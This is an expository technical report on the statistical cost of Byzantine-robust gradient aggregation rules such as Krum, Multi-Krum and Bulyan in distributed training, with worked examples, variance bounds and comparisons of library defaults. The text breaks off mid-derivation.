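# The statistical cost of robust aggregation rules that keep only one or a few worker gradients

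## Background: why some rules keep only one gradient, and how they choose it

Distributed training uses many computers at once to fit one machine-learning model. Each computer, or worker, calculates from its own sample of data how the model's parameters should change, and a central server combines the workers' results into a single update using a function called the aggregation rule. Most systems use an average. A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a function whose result a few faulty or hostile workers cannot control.

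At every step, several of the best-known robust rules keep the gradient of one worker, or of a chosen few, and discard the rest. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Krum, which keeps exactly one. A "Byzantine" worker is one that may do anything. Two descendants of Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan, keep more gradients. Since most workers are honest most of the time, most of what these rules discard comes from honest workers, and the model learns from noisier updates.

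### One step of training, and what averaging buys

A model is a list of d numbers, the parameter vector x. A loss function L(x) measures how badly the model performs, and its gradient, also a vector of length d, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly moves x a small step in the opposite direction. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all the data at every step, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a random sample. One step of distributed SGD works as follows.

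1. The server sends the current parameters x to all n workers.
2. Each honest worker i draws b examples at random and calculates from them an estimate Gᵢ of the true gradient g.
3. The server applies its aggregation rule F to the n vectors that arrive.
4. The server replaces x with x − γ·F(G₁, …, Gₙ), where γ is the learning rate, a small positive number.

The steps are synchronous: the server waits for everybody, and if a worker sends nothing it counts that worker's vector as zero.

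Blanchard and colleagues assume that the honest workers' gradient estimates are independent, come from the same distribution, and are unbiased, meaning that their expected value is the true gradient g. The worker variance V = E‖Gᵢ − g‖² is the expected squared distance between one honest worker's estimate Gᵢ and g. If the gradient has d coordinates and σ² is the average variance of a single coordinate, then V = dσ². A worker that uses b times as many examples divides its V by b.

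Averaging does the same thing across workers. The error of the average is (1/n)·Σ(Gᵢ − g), and its square expands into n² products. A product of two different workers' errors has expectation zero, because the errors are independent and each has mean zero. Only the n squares survive, each with expectation V:

E‖(1/n)·ΣGᵢ − g‖² = (1/n²)·nV = V/n.

Averaging the gradients of twenty-five workers gives an update as precise as one worker would produce from twenty-five times the data. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) notes that averaging is optimal when every worker follows the protocol and the system is synchronous.

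### Malicious workers, and why the average fails

Workers do not always send the server correct gradients. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the published version of the Krum paper, lists software bugs, network delays, biased local data and attackers among the causes. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) adds hardware failures and corrupted local data. The problem is worse in federated learning, where hospitals, banks or phones train a shared model without handing over their data, so the server cannot inspect it.

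The theory covers all of these with the worst-case assumption that up to f of the n workers are malicious. They can send any vectors, they know the aggregation rule and the honest gradients before they send anything, and they can coordinate. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) also specifies that the adversary acts only through the f vectors it submits and cannot alter the server's state, impersonate an honest worker or delay messages.

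The number f is set in advance. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe it in a 2019 paper as a contract between the system's designer and its user. A server with f = 5 discards the same amount of work whether five workers attack or none do.

The running example in this report has n = 25 workers, f = 5 and a model with d = 1,000,000 parameters. These sizes are modest but realistic. The 2019 paper includes this combination in its timing tests, and the network that El Mhamdi and colleagues trained in 2018 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, has about a million parameters. If each coordinate of an honest gradient has a standard deviation of 0.001, then V = 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1. When five workers are malicious, the ideal result is the honest average, which is the mean of the 20 honest gradients. Its expected squared error is V/20 = 0.05. No server can calculate the honest average,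 because it does not know which workers are honest.

The ordinary average is no substitute, because one malicious worker controls it completely. Blanchard and colleagues prove this in a line, for any rule of the form Σλᵢ·Gᵢ with non-zero weights λᵢ. Let U be the vector that the malicious worker, number n, wants the server to use. It sends

Gₙ = (1/λₙ)·(U − λ₁G₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Gₙ₋₁).

When the server multiplies worker n's vector by λₙ and adds the other terms, everything except U cancels. Reweighting the average does not help unless the server sets λₙ to zero, which requires knowing which worker to exclude.

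For example, suppose five honest workers send the two-dimensional gradients A = (0, 4), B = (2, 1), C = (3, 4), D = (4, 2) and E = (6, 4). Their sum is (15, 15) and their average is (3, 3). If the server takes a plain average of all the gradients it receives, a sixth, dishonest worker Z can change that average to (−5, −5), which points the opposite way and would increase the loss. To do this, Z sends 6·(−5, −5) − (15, 15) = (−45, −45).

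### The vector closest to all the others

Because Z's vector is very far from the rest, the server could block it by outputting the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This rule stops Z acting alone, but Blanchard and colleagues show that two malicious workers can defeat it.

Two colluding workers can defeat a rule that keeps the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. For any point x, the sum of squared distances from x to n vectors equals n times the squared distance from x to their average, plus a constant that does not depend on x. The rule therefore picks the gradient nearest the average, which a malicious worker can control. One colluder sends a gradient that moves the average away from the honest gradients, and the other sends a gradient at the new average, which the rule then selects.

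Suppose a seventh worker, Y, joins Z and sends (−5, −5). The average of all seven is still (−5, −5), because adding a point at the mean doesn't change the mean. Y's sum of squared distances is 3,868. The lowest sum for an honest vector is B's, at 4,463, nearly all of it from the distance to Z, so the server picks Y. With f malicious workers, the same attack has f − 1 of them send distant vectors and the last send the mean of all the other vectors.

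Squaring the distances matters to this particular attack. With plain distances, the rule would choose B (sum about 89) over Y (about 114), because a remote vector would then add to each sum only in proportion to its distance.

### Krum

A different repair looks for a majority. The server examines every subset of n − f vectors, finds the most tightly packed one and averages it. El Mhamdi and colleagues call this rule Brute. It needs only n ≥ 2f + 1 workers, but the number of subsets explodes: for 57 workers, 27 of them malicious, they count about 1.4 × 10¹⁶, which would take more than five months per update at a billion subsets a second. (The running example has a manageable 53,130.)

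Krum draws on both ideas. It scores each vector by its distances to the others, as the closest-to-all rule does, but leaves out the remote ones, so a decoy such as Z does not influence the choice.

1. For each vector Gᵢ, calculate the squared distance to every other vector.
2. Add up the n − f − 2 smallest of these. The sum is the score of worker i.
3. Output the vector with the lowest score. In a tie, take the worker with the lowest number.

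Krum's score uses n − f − 2 neighbours, one fewer than the n − f − 1 honest colleagues of an honest worker. This leaves f + 1 vectors outside each neighbourhood, of which at most f can be malicious. At least one is therefore honest, so a malicious neighbour of an honest vector is no farther from it than some other honest vector. Up to f of the neighbours in any score may be malicious, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. Requiring this number to be at least 1 gives the condition n ≥ 2f + 3. Blanchard and colleagues use these two facts to prove that Krum's output stays within a bounded distance of the true gradient when the noise is small enough, even on steps when the selected vector is malicious.

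With 25 workers and f = 5, the server calculates 300 pairwise distances, and each score counts the 18 nearest vectors and ignores the other 6. Computing time grows quadratically with n but only linearly with d, which is more important for large models.

The example uses seven vectors in the plane, the minimum for Krum when f = 2, because 2f + 3 = 7. Each vector's score is the sum of the squared distances to its 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 nearest neighbours. For D = (4, 2), the squared distances are 2² + 1² = 5 to B, 1² + 2² = 5 to C and 2² + 2² = 8 to E. A, Y and Z are farther away (20, 130 and 4,610), so D's score is 5 + 5 + 8 = 18. The table gives this score for all seven vectors, along with their scores under two other methods.

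| Worker | Vector | Sum over all six others | Three smallest squared distances | Krum score | Score with four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 4) | 4,610 | 9, 13, 20 | 42 | 78 |
| B | (2, 1) | 4,463 | 5, 10, 13 | 28 | 53 |
| C | (3, 4) | 4,883 | 5, 9, 9 | 23 | 33 |
| D | (4, 2) | 4,778 | 5, 5, 8 | **18** | 38 |
| E | (6, 4) | 5,282 | 8, 9, 25 | 42 | 78 |
| Y | (−5, −5) | **3,868** | 85, 106, 130 | 321 | 466 |
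| Z | (−45, −45) | 26,268 | 3,200, 4,325, 4,426 | 11,951 | 16,561 |

Krum outputs D. The colluders have failed, because Y's score is almost eighteen times D's. But the server now updates the model using only D's gradient, (4, 2), which is a squared distance of 2 from the honest average, (3, 3). It discards the gradients that A, B, C and E computed.

### Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues saw this waste and proposed a rule that averages m vectors. In their version, the server runs Krum, sets aside the vector it selects, and repeats this on the rest until it has m vectors. They require n − m > 2f + 2, which means m ≤ 12 for 25 workers and f = 5.

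The limit is there because the neighbourhoods shrink with each selection while f stays the same. Without it, if f = 2 and two of seven vectors had been selected and removed, each score would count only 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 neighbour. If Y and Z sent the same vector, however far from the others, both would then score zero, the lowest possible score, and one of them would be selected.

Repetition also multiplies the computation by m. In the closing remarks of the same paper, Blanchard and colleagues suggest an alternative that takes less computation, which is to score every vector once and average the m vectors with the lowest scores. They did not prove that this one-pass rule is resilient, but later authors and programmers usually mean it when they refer to Multi-Krum. El-Mhamdi and colleagues used it in 2019 with m = n − f − 2, which keeps 18 of the 25 vectors. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues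 (2026) observe in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that practitioners prefer it to Krum, and they single out m = n − f, which keeps 20.

For the seven vectors, m = n − f − 2 is 3. D, C and B have the lowest scores, and their average is (3, 7/3), at a squared distance of 0.44 from the honest average, compared with 2 for Krum. With m = n − f = 5, the server also includes A and E, and the result is exactly the honest average, (3, 3). This example is favorable because the malicious vectors, Y and Z, are far from the honest ones. A rule that keeps 5 of 7 vectors can include malicious vectors that are closer to the honest ones, and when m = n − f, each malicious vector included replaces an honest one.

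### Bulyan

Krum and Multi-Krum score a vector by its overall distance from others, so a small difference on every coordinate can produce the same score as a huge difference on one. El Mhamdi and colleagues exploited this in a 2018 attack in which malicious workers send the average of the honest gradients with a large amount added to a single coordinate.

In the running example, two honest gradients are at an expected squared distance of 2V = 2 from each other. The average of 20 honest gradients is at an expected squared distance of 0.95 from each of them. Adding 1 to one coordinate of that average raises this distance to about 1.95. The forged vector is still closer to an honest gradient than another honest gradient typically is, although one of its coordinates is wrong by 1,000 standard deviations.

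El Mhamdi and colleagues propose Bulyan as the remedy. Its first stage can use various selecting rules, including Krum.

1. Run Krum on the received vectors, move the winner to a selection set, and repeat until the set holds θ = n − 2f vectors.
2. For each of the d coordinates separately, find the median of the θ selected values.
3. For each coordinate, output the average of the β = θ − 2f values closest to that median.

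The rule needs n ≥ 4f + 3 workers. With f = 5 malicious workers the minimum is 23, so 25 workers are enough. The server selects θ = 15 vectors and, for each coordinate, averages the β = 5 values nearest the median. At most 5 of the 15 selected vectors are malicious, so most values in every coordinate are honest and the median stays within their range. A value that is wrong by 1,000 standard deviations is far from the median, so the server drops it.

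Bulyan's second stage can average different workers on different coordinates. Suppose f = 1 and n = 7, so θ = 5 and β = 3, and suppose the first stage has selected A to E from the example above. Their first coordinates are 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The median is 3, and the three nearest values are 2, 3 and 4, which average 3. Their second coordinates are 4, 1, 4, 2 and 4. The median is 4, and the three nearest values are all 4. The output is (3, 4), with the first coordinate coming from B, C and D and the second from A, C and E. Bulyan thus uses parts of many gradients but averages only β values on each coordinate.

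The last call of Krum receives too few vectors, although El Mhamdi and colleagues state that n ≥ 4f + 3 guarantees every call the 2f + 3 it requires. By then the server has removed θ − 1 vectors and 2f + 1 remain, which in the running example is 11 instead of 13. Each score then counts 4 neighbours, so five malicious workers with identical vectors would all score zero. The median stage limits the damage because most of the selected vectors are still honest. The multi-Bulyan rule that El-Mhamdi and colleagues published in 2019 sets θ = n − 2f − 2 instead, which leaves exactly 13 vectors for the last call. With 25 workers, this lowers θ to 13 and β to 3. The rule still computes the medians from the single winners, but in the averaging stage it replaces each selected gradient with the Multi-Krum average from the same call.

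### Which version the software runs

"Krum" and "Multi-Krum" refer to slightly different functions in different places, and the differences can change which vector wins. The size of the neighbourhood, for example, varies between papers. Bareilles and colleagues score a vector by its n − f nearest points, including the vector itself at distance zero. That leaves n − f − 1 others, one more than in the 2017 definition, though they describe the two definitions as the same. For the seven vectors this means four neighbours. C then has the lowest score, 33, and D comes second with 38, as the last column of the table shows. C is at squared distance 1 from the honest average and D is at 2, so the larger neighbourhood happens to do better here. It does better because the two malicious vectors are far away. Each honest vector's score therefore covers only the other four honest vectors, and the one nearest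 the honest average scores lowest.

Software defaults matter more, because they determine how many contributions a user discards by leaving the settings alone. In Flower, a widely used framework for federated learning, the Multi-Krum strategy class by default sets the number of nodes to select to 1 and the number of malicious nodes to 0 (Flower Labs, *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*, 2025). A user who keeps these defaults gets single-vector Krum with f = 0, which discards 24 of 25 contributions even though the setting allows for no malicious nodes. Flower applies the rule to the parameters of the models that the nodes return, and weights any average by the number of examples. The function also doesn't check that n ≥ 2f + 3. When n − f − 2 falls below 1, it uses one neighbour, so the rule selects a forgery if two forgeries are identical.

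Blades, a benchmark suite for robust federated learning, also keeps one vector by default. Its *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.multikrum* squares the distances twice, so the scores are sums of fourth powers of distances, and a single remote neighbour affects a score more than in the original. Blades still selects D in the seven-vector example. Calicarpa's *Krum / Multi-Krum*, the reference page of a library for such rules, instead gives the default as m = n − f − 2, the value from the 2019 paper.

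In P2PFL, a federated learning library, "Krum" is described as choosing the model with the smallest sum of distances to all other models. This is the closest-to-all rule, which lacks the step that makes Krum robust. If the distances are squared, Y and Z defeat it.

The table sets these versions side by side for 25 workers, with f = 5 except where the default is 0.

| Version | Other vectors in each score | Vectors kept |
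|---|---|---|
| Krum, Blanchard and colleagues | 18 | 1 |
| Multi-Krum, El-Mhamdi and colleagues | 18 | 18 |
| Multi-Krum with m = n − f, Bareilles and colleagues | 19 | 20 |
| Default Multi-Krum, Flower Labs (f = 0) | 23 | 1 |
| Default Multi-Krum, Blades | 18 | 1 |
| "Krum" as documented, P2PFL | 24 | 1 |

Implementations of Bulyan also differ. The version in Flower Labs' *Code source de flwr.serverapp.strategy.bulyan* (2025) selects its θ = n − 2f vectors in one pass of Multi-Krum instead of by repeated Krum. This avoids the shrinking neighbourhoods because it computes every score from the full set of replies. If fewer than 4f + 3 replies arrive, the server skips aggregation for that round, and the replies it did receive go unused.

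### Measuring the loss

Two measures, together with the worker variance V, describe the statistical loss from using a selecting rule. One is statistical efficiency, the expected squared error of the honest average divided by that of the rule, with both errors measured from the true gradient g. The honest average therefore has efficiency 1. In the running example with five malicious workers, its expected squared error is 0.05, so a rule with an expected squared error of 0.5 would have an efficiency of 0.1. The distances of 2 and 0.44 in the seven-vector example are a different quantity, since they are measured from the rule's output to the honest average for one particular set of vectors.

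The selection rate is the share of steps in which the server keeps a malicious worker's gradient. If five of the 25 workers were malicious, picking one worker at random would give a selection rate of 20 per cent, which is a baseline for judging Krum. For rules that keep several gradients, the corresponding measure is the malicious share of the kept gradients. The "influence" function in Calicarpa's library calculates this share for Multi-Krum from a list of honest gradients and a list of malicious ones. If 3 of the 18 selected gradients were malicious, it would return about 0.17.

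## Calculating the noise left in a step when every worker is honest

Suppose all 25 workers are honest but the server still runs its rule with f = 5. The best possible update would be the average of all 25 gradients, which has an expected squared error of V/25 = 0.04V. For Gaussian noise, the table gives each rule's expected squared error and its statistical efficiency, which is 0.04V divided by that error.

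| Rule (25 honest workers, f = 5, d = 1,000,000) | Expected squared error, in units of V | Statistical efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 25 | 0.040 | 1 |
| Average of 20, or Multi-Krum with m = 20 | 0.050 | 0.80 |
| Multi-Krum with m = 18 | 0.056 | 0.72 |
| Multi-Krum with m = 12 | 0.083 | 0.48 |
| Bulyan (θ = 15, β = 5) | about 0.14 | about 0.29 |
| Krum | about 1.00 | 0.04 |

These figures assume that every honest gradient is Gᵢ = g + eᵢ, where the error eᵢ has d independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance σ². The noise is therefore isotropic, or equally strong in every direction. Increasing the batch size b divides V and every error in the table by the same factor, so the efficiencies do not depend on b. Their effect on training time has to be calculated separately.

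Every error in the table except Bulyan's is V/m, where m is the number of gradients kept. That would be exactly right if the server chose m workers at random before seeing any gradients. But Krum and Multi-Krum select central gradients, which could in principle make their output more precise than a random choice. El-Mhamdi and colleagues obtain their ratio of m/n for Multi-Krum by treating the m selected gradients as m ordinary estimates. Blanchard and colleagues likewise remark that an honest vector chosen by Krum has the same distribution as any honest gradient. Neither is strictly true, because a gradient selected for being central is not a typical one. Whether the difference matters depends on the number of dimensions.

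### An oracle that picks the best gradient

An oracle that outputs the received gradient nearest to the true gradient g has the smallest error of any rule that outputs a single received gradient. If the oracle does little better than a random choice, then neither Krum nor a version of Krum with a different score can do much better either.

The squared error of one gradient is ‖eᵢ‖² = σ²Xᵢ, where Xᵢ is the sum of the squares of d standard normal variables. Xᵢ has a chi-square distribution with mean d and standard deviation √(2d), so the squared error has mean dσ² = V and standard deviation V·√(2/d). For a million parameters, the standard deviation is 0.0014V, because large and small errors in individual coordinates average out. Nearly all honest gradients therefore have a squared distance from g within half a per cent of V, so they lie in a thin shell around g, with almost none near g.

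A short proof turns this into a limit on the oracle. For any s > 0,

E[exp(−sXᵢ)] = (1 + 2s)^(−d/2) ≤ exp(−sd + s²d),

where the inequality follows from ln(1 + u) ≥ u − u²/2 for u ≥ 0.

1. Let X_min be the smallest of the n values. Then exp(−sX_min) is the largest of the n exponentials, so it is no larger than their sum.
2. Taking expectations gives E[exp(−sX_min)] ≤ n·exp(−sd + s²d).
3. By Jensen's inequality, exp(−s·E[X_min]) is no larger than the left-hand side. Taking logarithms and dividing by −s gives E[X_min] ≥ d − sd − (ln n)/s.
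4. The choice s = √((ln n)/d) makes this bound as strong as possible, and multiplying by σ² gives

E[smallest ‖eᵢ‖²] ≥ V·(1 − 2√((ln n)/d)).

With n = 25 and d = 1,000,000, the oracle saves at most 0.36 per cent. We can estimate the saving directly as 0.28 per cent, since the smallest of 25 standard normal values is on average 1.97 below the mean, and 1.97 × 0.0014 is 0.0028. By the same argument, applied to the largest distance, even the worst of the 25 gradients has an expected squared error of at most 1.0036V. Krum's expected squared error must therefore lie between 0.9964V and 1.0036V.

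So Krum performs poorly because it keeps only one gradient, not because of its score. Xia, Tao and Li (2020), in *Defenses against Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Deep Neural Networks*, complain that Krum offers almost no improvement over training on a single machine, and the bound supports this for the noise in one step. Adding workers hardly helps. With 10,000 workers, the oracle would reduce the error by at most 0.6 per cent, while the average of all their gradients would have an error of 0.0001V.

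The distances that Krum compares are just as uniform. The squared distance between two honest gradients has mean 2V and the same relative spread of 0.14 per cent, so the 300 pairwise squared distances in the running example nearly all fall between 1.99 and 2.01. Krum is therefore choosing among near-ties, which is harmless when every worker is honest but also nearly useless. El-Mhamdi and colleagues observe that distances become almost meaningless in very high dimension, and that attackers can exploit this.

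### The best subset of m gradients

The argument extends to Multi-Krum with one change. Take any fixed subset of m workers. The error of their average is again Gaussian, with variance σ²/m in each coordinate, so its squared length has mean V/m and the same relative spread as before. An oracle for Multi-Krum would compare all the subsets of size m, of which there are C(n, m). These averages overlap and are far from independent, but the proof never used independence: step 1 only replaces the largest of several positive numbers by their sum. The expected squared error of the best subset is therefore at least

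(V/m)·(1 − 2√(ln C(n, m)/d)).

For n = 25 and m = 18 there are 480,700 subsets, a number whose natural logarithm is 13.1. Choosing the best subset lowers the error by at most 0.7 per cent, from 0.0556V to 0.0552V. The reduction is at most 0.8 per cent for any value of m.

An expected value could still hide occasional steps in which some subset is much better. A tail bound rules this out. Markov's inequality, applied to exp(−sX) with s = √(t/d), gives for a single chi-square variable

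P(X ≤ d − 2√(dt)) ≤ exp(−t).

The probability that at least one of the 480,700 subsets falls below this level is at most 480,700·exp(−t). Setting t = 26.9 makes this bound one in a million, and 2√(t/d) is then 0.0104. So in all but one step in a million, every subset of 18 workers has a squared error no more than about 1 per cent below V/18.

This calculation applies to every rule that averages a subset of whole gradients, however it chooses them. FABA, one of the rules Xia and colleagues propose, repeatedly deletes the gradient farthest from the current mean until it has removed the assumed share of malicious workers. With 25 workers and an assumed share of 20 per cent, FABA averages 20 gradients. Its error when every worker is honest is about 0.05V, the same as for Multi-Krum with m = 20, although the two rules may well keep different workers' gradients.

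### Fewer dimensions

The oracle fails because d is far larger than ln n. When d is small, some of the 25 gradients will be close to the true gradient by chance, and selecting them would greatly reduce the noise in the step.

The probability that one gradient lands within a small radius r of g is proportional to rᵈ, because the volume of a ball in d dimensions scales as rᵈ. With n workers, the nearest gradient is roughly at the radius where n·rᵈ reaches a constant, so its squared distance r² shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/d). In one dimension this is 1/n², faster than the 1/n rate of averaging. In two dimensions the expected squared distance is exactly V/n, the same as for the average, because the squared error of one gradient then has an exponential distribution and the smallest of n exponential variables has 1/n of their mean. In three or more dimensions the oracle's error shrinks more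 slowly than the average's as n grows.

| Dimensions d | Squared error of the nearest of 25 gradients, in units of V | Factor by which n must grow to halve it, once n is large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0045 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 32 |
| 100 | 0.74 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | about 10¹⁵⁰ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.997 | a number of 150,515 digits |

The average of all 25 gradients has an error of 0.04V in every row. A two-dimensional example, like the seven-vector one used to introduce Krum, therefore makes selection look far more useful than it is for a neural network. Krum's choice in that example was visibly more central than most of the honest vectors, but in a million dimensions no gradient is visibly more central than another.

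### Krum in one dimension

Krum lacks the oracle's access to g, so it will not match these figures even in low dimension. In one dimension, its error can be worked out because Krum nearly coincides with least trimmed squares, an older statistical method. The derivation below is not a published result about Krum, and one of its steps is heuristic.

Least trimmed squares, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984, estimates the centre of n numbers as the point whose h smallest squared distances to the data have the lowest sum. Berenguer-Rico, Johansen and Nielsen (2021), in *A model where the Least Trimmed Squares estimator is maximum likelihood*, explain that in one dimension this is the mean of the h consecutive sorted numbers with the smallest variance. Krum minimises the same sum but chooses only among the received values. Since a received value is at distance zero from itself, Krum's n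 − f − 2 neighbours correspond to h = n − f − 1. The larger neighbourhood that Bareilles and colleagues use corresponds to h = n − f.

For the numbers 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6 with h = 3, the three consecutive values with the smallest variance are 2, 3 and 4, so least trimmed squares outputs their mean, 3. Krum with two neighbours also outputs 3, which has the lowest score, 1 + 1 = 2. In general, the least-trimmed-squares estimate falls between two received values and Krum picks a received value nearby. The gaps between neighbouring values near the centre shrink like 1/n, while the error of the estimate shrinks only like 1/√n. Heuristically, then, restricting the output to received values should add almost no error when there are many workers.

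Let q be the share of values each score covers, and set g = 0 and σ = 1. The window around the true centre that contains a share q of the values runs from −z to z, where z is the normal quantile at (1 + q)/2. Let φ be the normal density.

1. At the minimum, the estimate equals the mean of the values inside its own window, so the deviations of those values from the estimate add up to zero.
2. With the window at the true centre, the sum of the deviations divided by n is pure noise. It has mean 0 and variance A/n, where A = ∫t²φ(t)dt from −z to z. Integration by parts gives A = q − 2zφ(z).
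3. Moving the window a small distance δ to the right changes the expected value of this quantity by −Aδ. The shift lowers every deviation in the window, which contributes −qδ. But the window also takes in new values on the right and drops old ones on the left, which contributes +2zφ(z)δ and cancels much of the change.
4. The estimate settles where the noise and the change balance, at noise/A. Its variance is (A/n)/A² = 1/(nA).

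The average has variance 1/n, so the efficiency of Krum in one dimension, with many workers, is

A = q − 2zφ(z).

This is 7.1 per cent at q = 0.5 and 24 per cent at q = 0.72 (18 neighbours out of 25). The numbers are so low for the reason given in step 3. When a window drifts to one side, it takes in new values there that partly support its new position, so the data only weakly limit its drift.

The published variance of least trimmed squares matches this result. In *A Comparison of Robust Estimators Based on Two Types of Trimming*, Dhar and Chaudhuri (2007) give a variance formula for any symmetric density, which they credit to Rousseeuw and Leroy. For the normal density, it reduces to 1/(q − 2zφ(z)).

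For 25 workers the formula is only a guide. Counting the point itself raises q from 0.72 to 0.76 and the efficiency to 29 per cent. With the definition of Bareilles and colleagues, q is 0.80 and the efficiency is 35 per cent. Across these three values of q, the squared error ranges from 0.11V to 0.17V. Small samples also do better than the formula predicts. In a simulation with 50 normal values and h at about half, Dhar and Chaudhuri found a standard error of 0.359 for least trimmed squares, where the formula gives 0.53. The simulated efficiency is therefore about 15 per cent instead of 7. Step 3 assumes that the window moves very little, but with 50 values it typically moves by half a standard deviation.

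The median had a standard error of only 0.175 in the same simulation, an efficiency of 65 per cent. With an odd number of workers, the median is a single received value, so in one dimension a rule can keep one worker's number without adding much noise, provided it picks the right one. Most of Krum's loss in one dimension comes from its score. In a million dimensions, however, the score makes no difference, and nearly all the loss comes from keeping one gradient.

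The low efficiency of least trimmed squares is also specific to clean data. Berenguer-Rico and colleagues prove that when the h good values are normal and all the other values lie outside their range, the estimate is asymptotically as precise as the mean of the good values. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, therefore argue that an estimator with low efficiency on clean data may still be preferable on contaminated data. A server that sets f = 5 when nobody is malicious loses precision by trimming honest values, but in one dimension that loss can disappear when there are real attackers whose values are far from the honest ones. In high dimension, Krum's loss remains even under attack, because one honest gradient has an error of about V either way.

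### Bulyan

Bulyan selects θ = 15 gradients and then, for each coordinate, averages the β = 5 values closest to the median of the 15. Its error is that of a kind of trimmed mean computed from 15 values. This is much smaller than V/5 = 0.2V, the error of averaging five random values, because the server uses all 15 values to find the five most central ones.

The limit on subset averages does not apply here, because Bulyan may use different workers for different coordinates. Each coordinate is a separate one-dimensional problem, where selection works. But the first stage selects whole gradients. One coordinate contributes about a millionth of each distance, so the choice of the 15 workers is practically independent of the values in that coordinate, and their values there behave like 15 independent draws.

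An ordinary trimmed mean discards equally many values from each end of the sorted list. Keeping the middle 5 of 15 in this way would give an error of about 1.29V/15 = 0.086V, by the standard large-sample formula. Bulyan's window is different, because the values nearest the median need not be equally many on each side. This adds noise. Let p = β/θ = 1/3, let z = 0.431 be the normal quantile at (1 + p)/2, and let c = 2zφ(z)/p = 0.94, which is how far the mean of the window moves when the median moves by one unit. For large θ, the squared error is K·V/θ with

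K = (p − 2zφ(z))/p² + 2c(φ(0) − φ(z))/(p·φ(0)) + πc²/2.

The first term (0.18) is the noise of the values within the window, and the last (1.39) is the noise in the window that comes from the median. The middle term (0.50) accounts for the correlation between the two. K is the sum of the three terms, 2.07, so Bulyan's error is about 0.14V.

Using only the median of the 15 values would give π/2 instead of 2.07, and an error of about 0.10V. Bulyan's final averaging therefore slightly increases the noise when the gradients are Gaussian and all workers are honest. The formula is approximate for only 15 values, but the difference is too large to be explained by the approximation. El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Bulyan without an adversary using 39 workers, with f declared as 9. In that configuration, the rule selects 21 gradients and averages 3 values per coordinate. The same formula gives an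 error of 0.087V, compared with 0.026V for the average, so the efficiency is again 0.29.

For multi-Bulyan, El-Mhamdi and colleagues state a ratio of (n − 2f − 2)/n, which is 0.52 in the running example. They get it by counting the gradients that the rule averages. The last stage selects values again within each coordinate, so this count is only a rough guide to the rule's variance.

### Noise that is neither isotropic nor equal

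Real gradients do not have the same variance in every direction. The layers of a network differ in scale, and many parameters in a layer respond together to the same examples, so a small number of directions can carry a large part of the noise. What matters for selection is then an effective dimension. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of the noise along its principal directions, which add up to V. The effective dimension is

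d_eff = V²/(λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The quantity d_eff equals d when all the variances are the same and is smaller otherwise. The proof about the oracle still holds with d_eff in place of d, because the only change is that each direction contributes its own factor (1 + 2sλₖ)^(−1/2).

If ten directions share half of V equally and the other half is spread over the remaining million or so, d_eff is 40. The spread-out half contributes 0.5V to the squared error of every gradient, and no selection can reduce it. In the ten dominant directions, the nearest of 25 gradients would have 0.34 times the usual error, as in the table above, so the oracle's total is about 0.5V + 0.5 × 0.34V = 0.67V. Krum does not know g, so its error would be between 0.67V and V, and its efficiency would be at most 0.06 instead of 0.04. Krum would come close to its one-dimensional performance only if nearly all of the noise lay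 in a handful of directions. Bulyan depends less on how the noise is spread across directions, since its second stage treats each coordinate separately and correlations between coordinates do not change the expected error there.

Workers can also use different batch sizes. If one of the 25 uses four times as many examples as the rest, its variance is V/4, and its expected squared distance to each of the others is 1.25V instead of 2V. Its Krum score is about 22.5V, compared with about 35V for the others, so in high dimension Krum selects this worker at almost every step. The error falls to 0.25V, which is still more than six times that of the plain average. The model then learns from one worker's data alone, which is harmless if all workers sample from the same source but may do considerable harm otherwise.

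Gaussian noise is symmetric, so flipping the sign of every error eᵢ gives an equally likely set of errors. The flip leaves all the distances unchanged, so Krum selects the same worker, and its output is therefore correct on average. Skewed or clustered gradients lack this symmetry, and for them the variance is only part of the error.

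## Converting noise per step into extra steps and samples

With 25 workers, five of them malicious, and 32 examples per worker per step, Krum's update has 20 times the expected squared error of the honest average. Training with Krum can take anywhere from about 1.9 times to nearly 20 times as many steps as training with the honest average, depending on how large the noise is relative to the gradient. Discarding gradients increases only the number of steps due to noise. Training would take many steps even with exact gradients, because the gradient changes as the parameters move, which limits how far each step can safely go.

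### The convergence bound

The standard bound comes from *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (Ghadimi and Lan, 2013). The paper assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that the gradient changes by at most κ times the distance the parameters move, but the loss need not be convex. It also assumes that the update is correct on average, which holds for Krum when every worker is honest and the noise is symmetric.

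Let R be the rule's expected squared error, which is V/m for a rule that keeps m honest gradients. Let Δ be the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss.

1. Smoothness limits the loss after one step with update F: L(x − γF) ≤ L(x) − γ⟨g, F⟩ + (κγ²/2)‖F‖², where ⟨g, F⟩ is the inner product.
2. On average over the noise, ⟨g, F⟩ equals ‖g‖² and ‖F‖² equals ‖g‖² + R. The expected loss therefore falls by at least γ(1 − κγ/2)‖g‖² − κγ²R/2.
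3. Over T steps the loss cannot fall by more than Δ in total. Adding up the steps and dividing by γT gives

(1 − κγ/2) · (average of E‖g‖² over the T steps) ≤ Δ/(γT) + κγR/2.

More steps reduce Δ/(γT) but not κγR/2. Only a lower learning rate γ reduces κγR/2, and it makes Δ/(γT) larger.

Suppose the aim is an average squared gradient of at most ε. The learning rate that guarantees this in the fewest steps is γ = ε/(κ(ε + R)), and the number of steps is then

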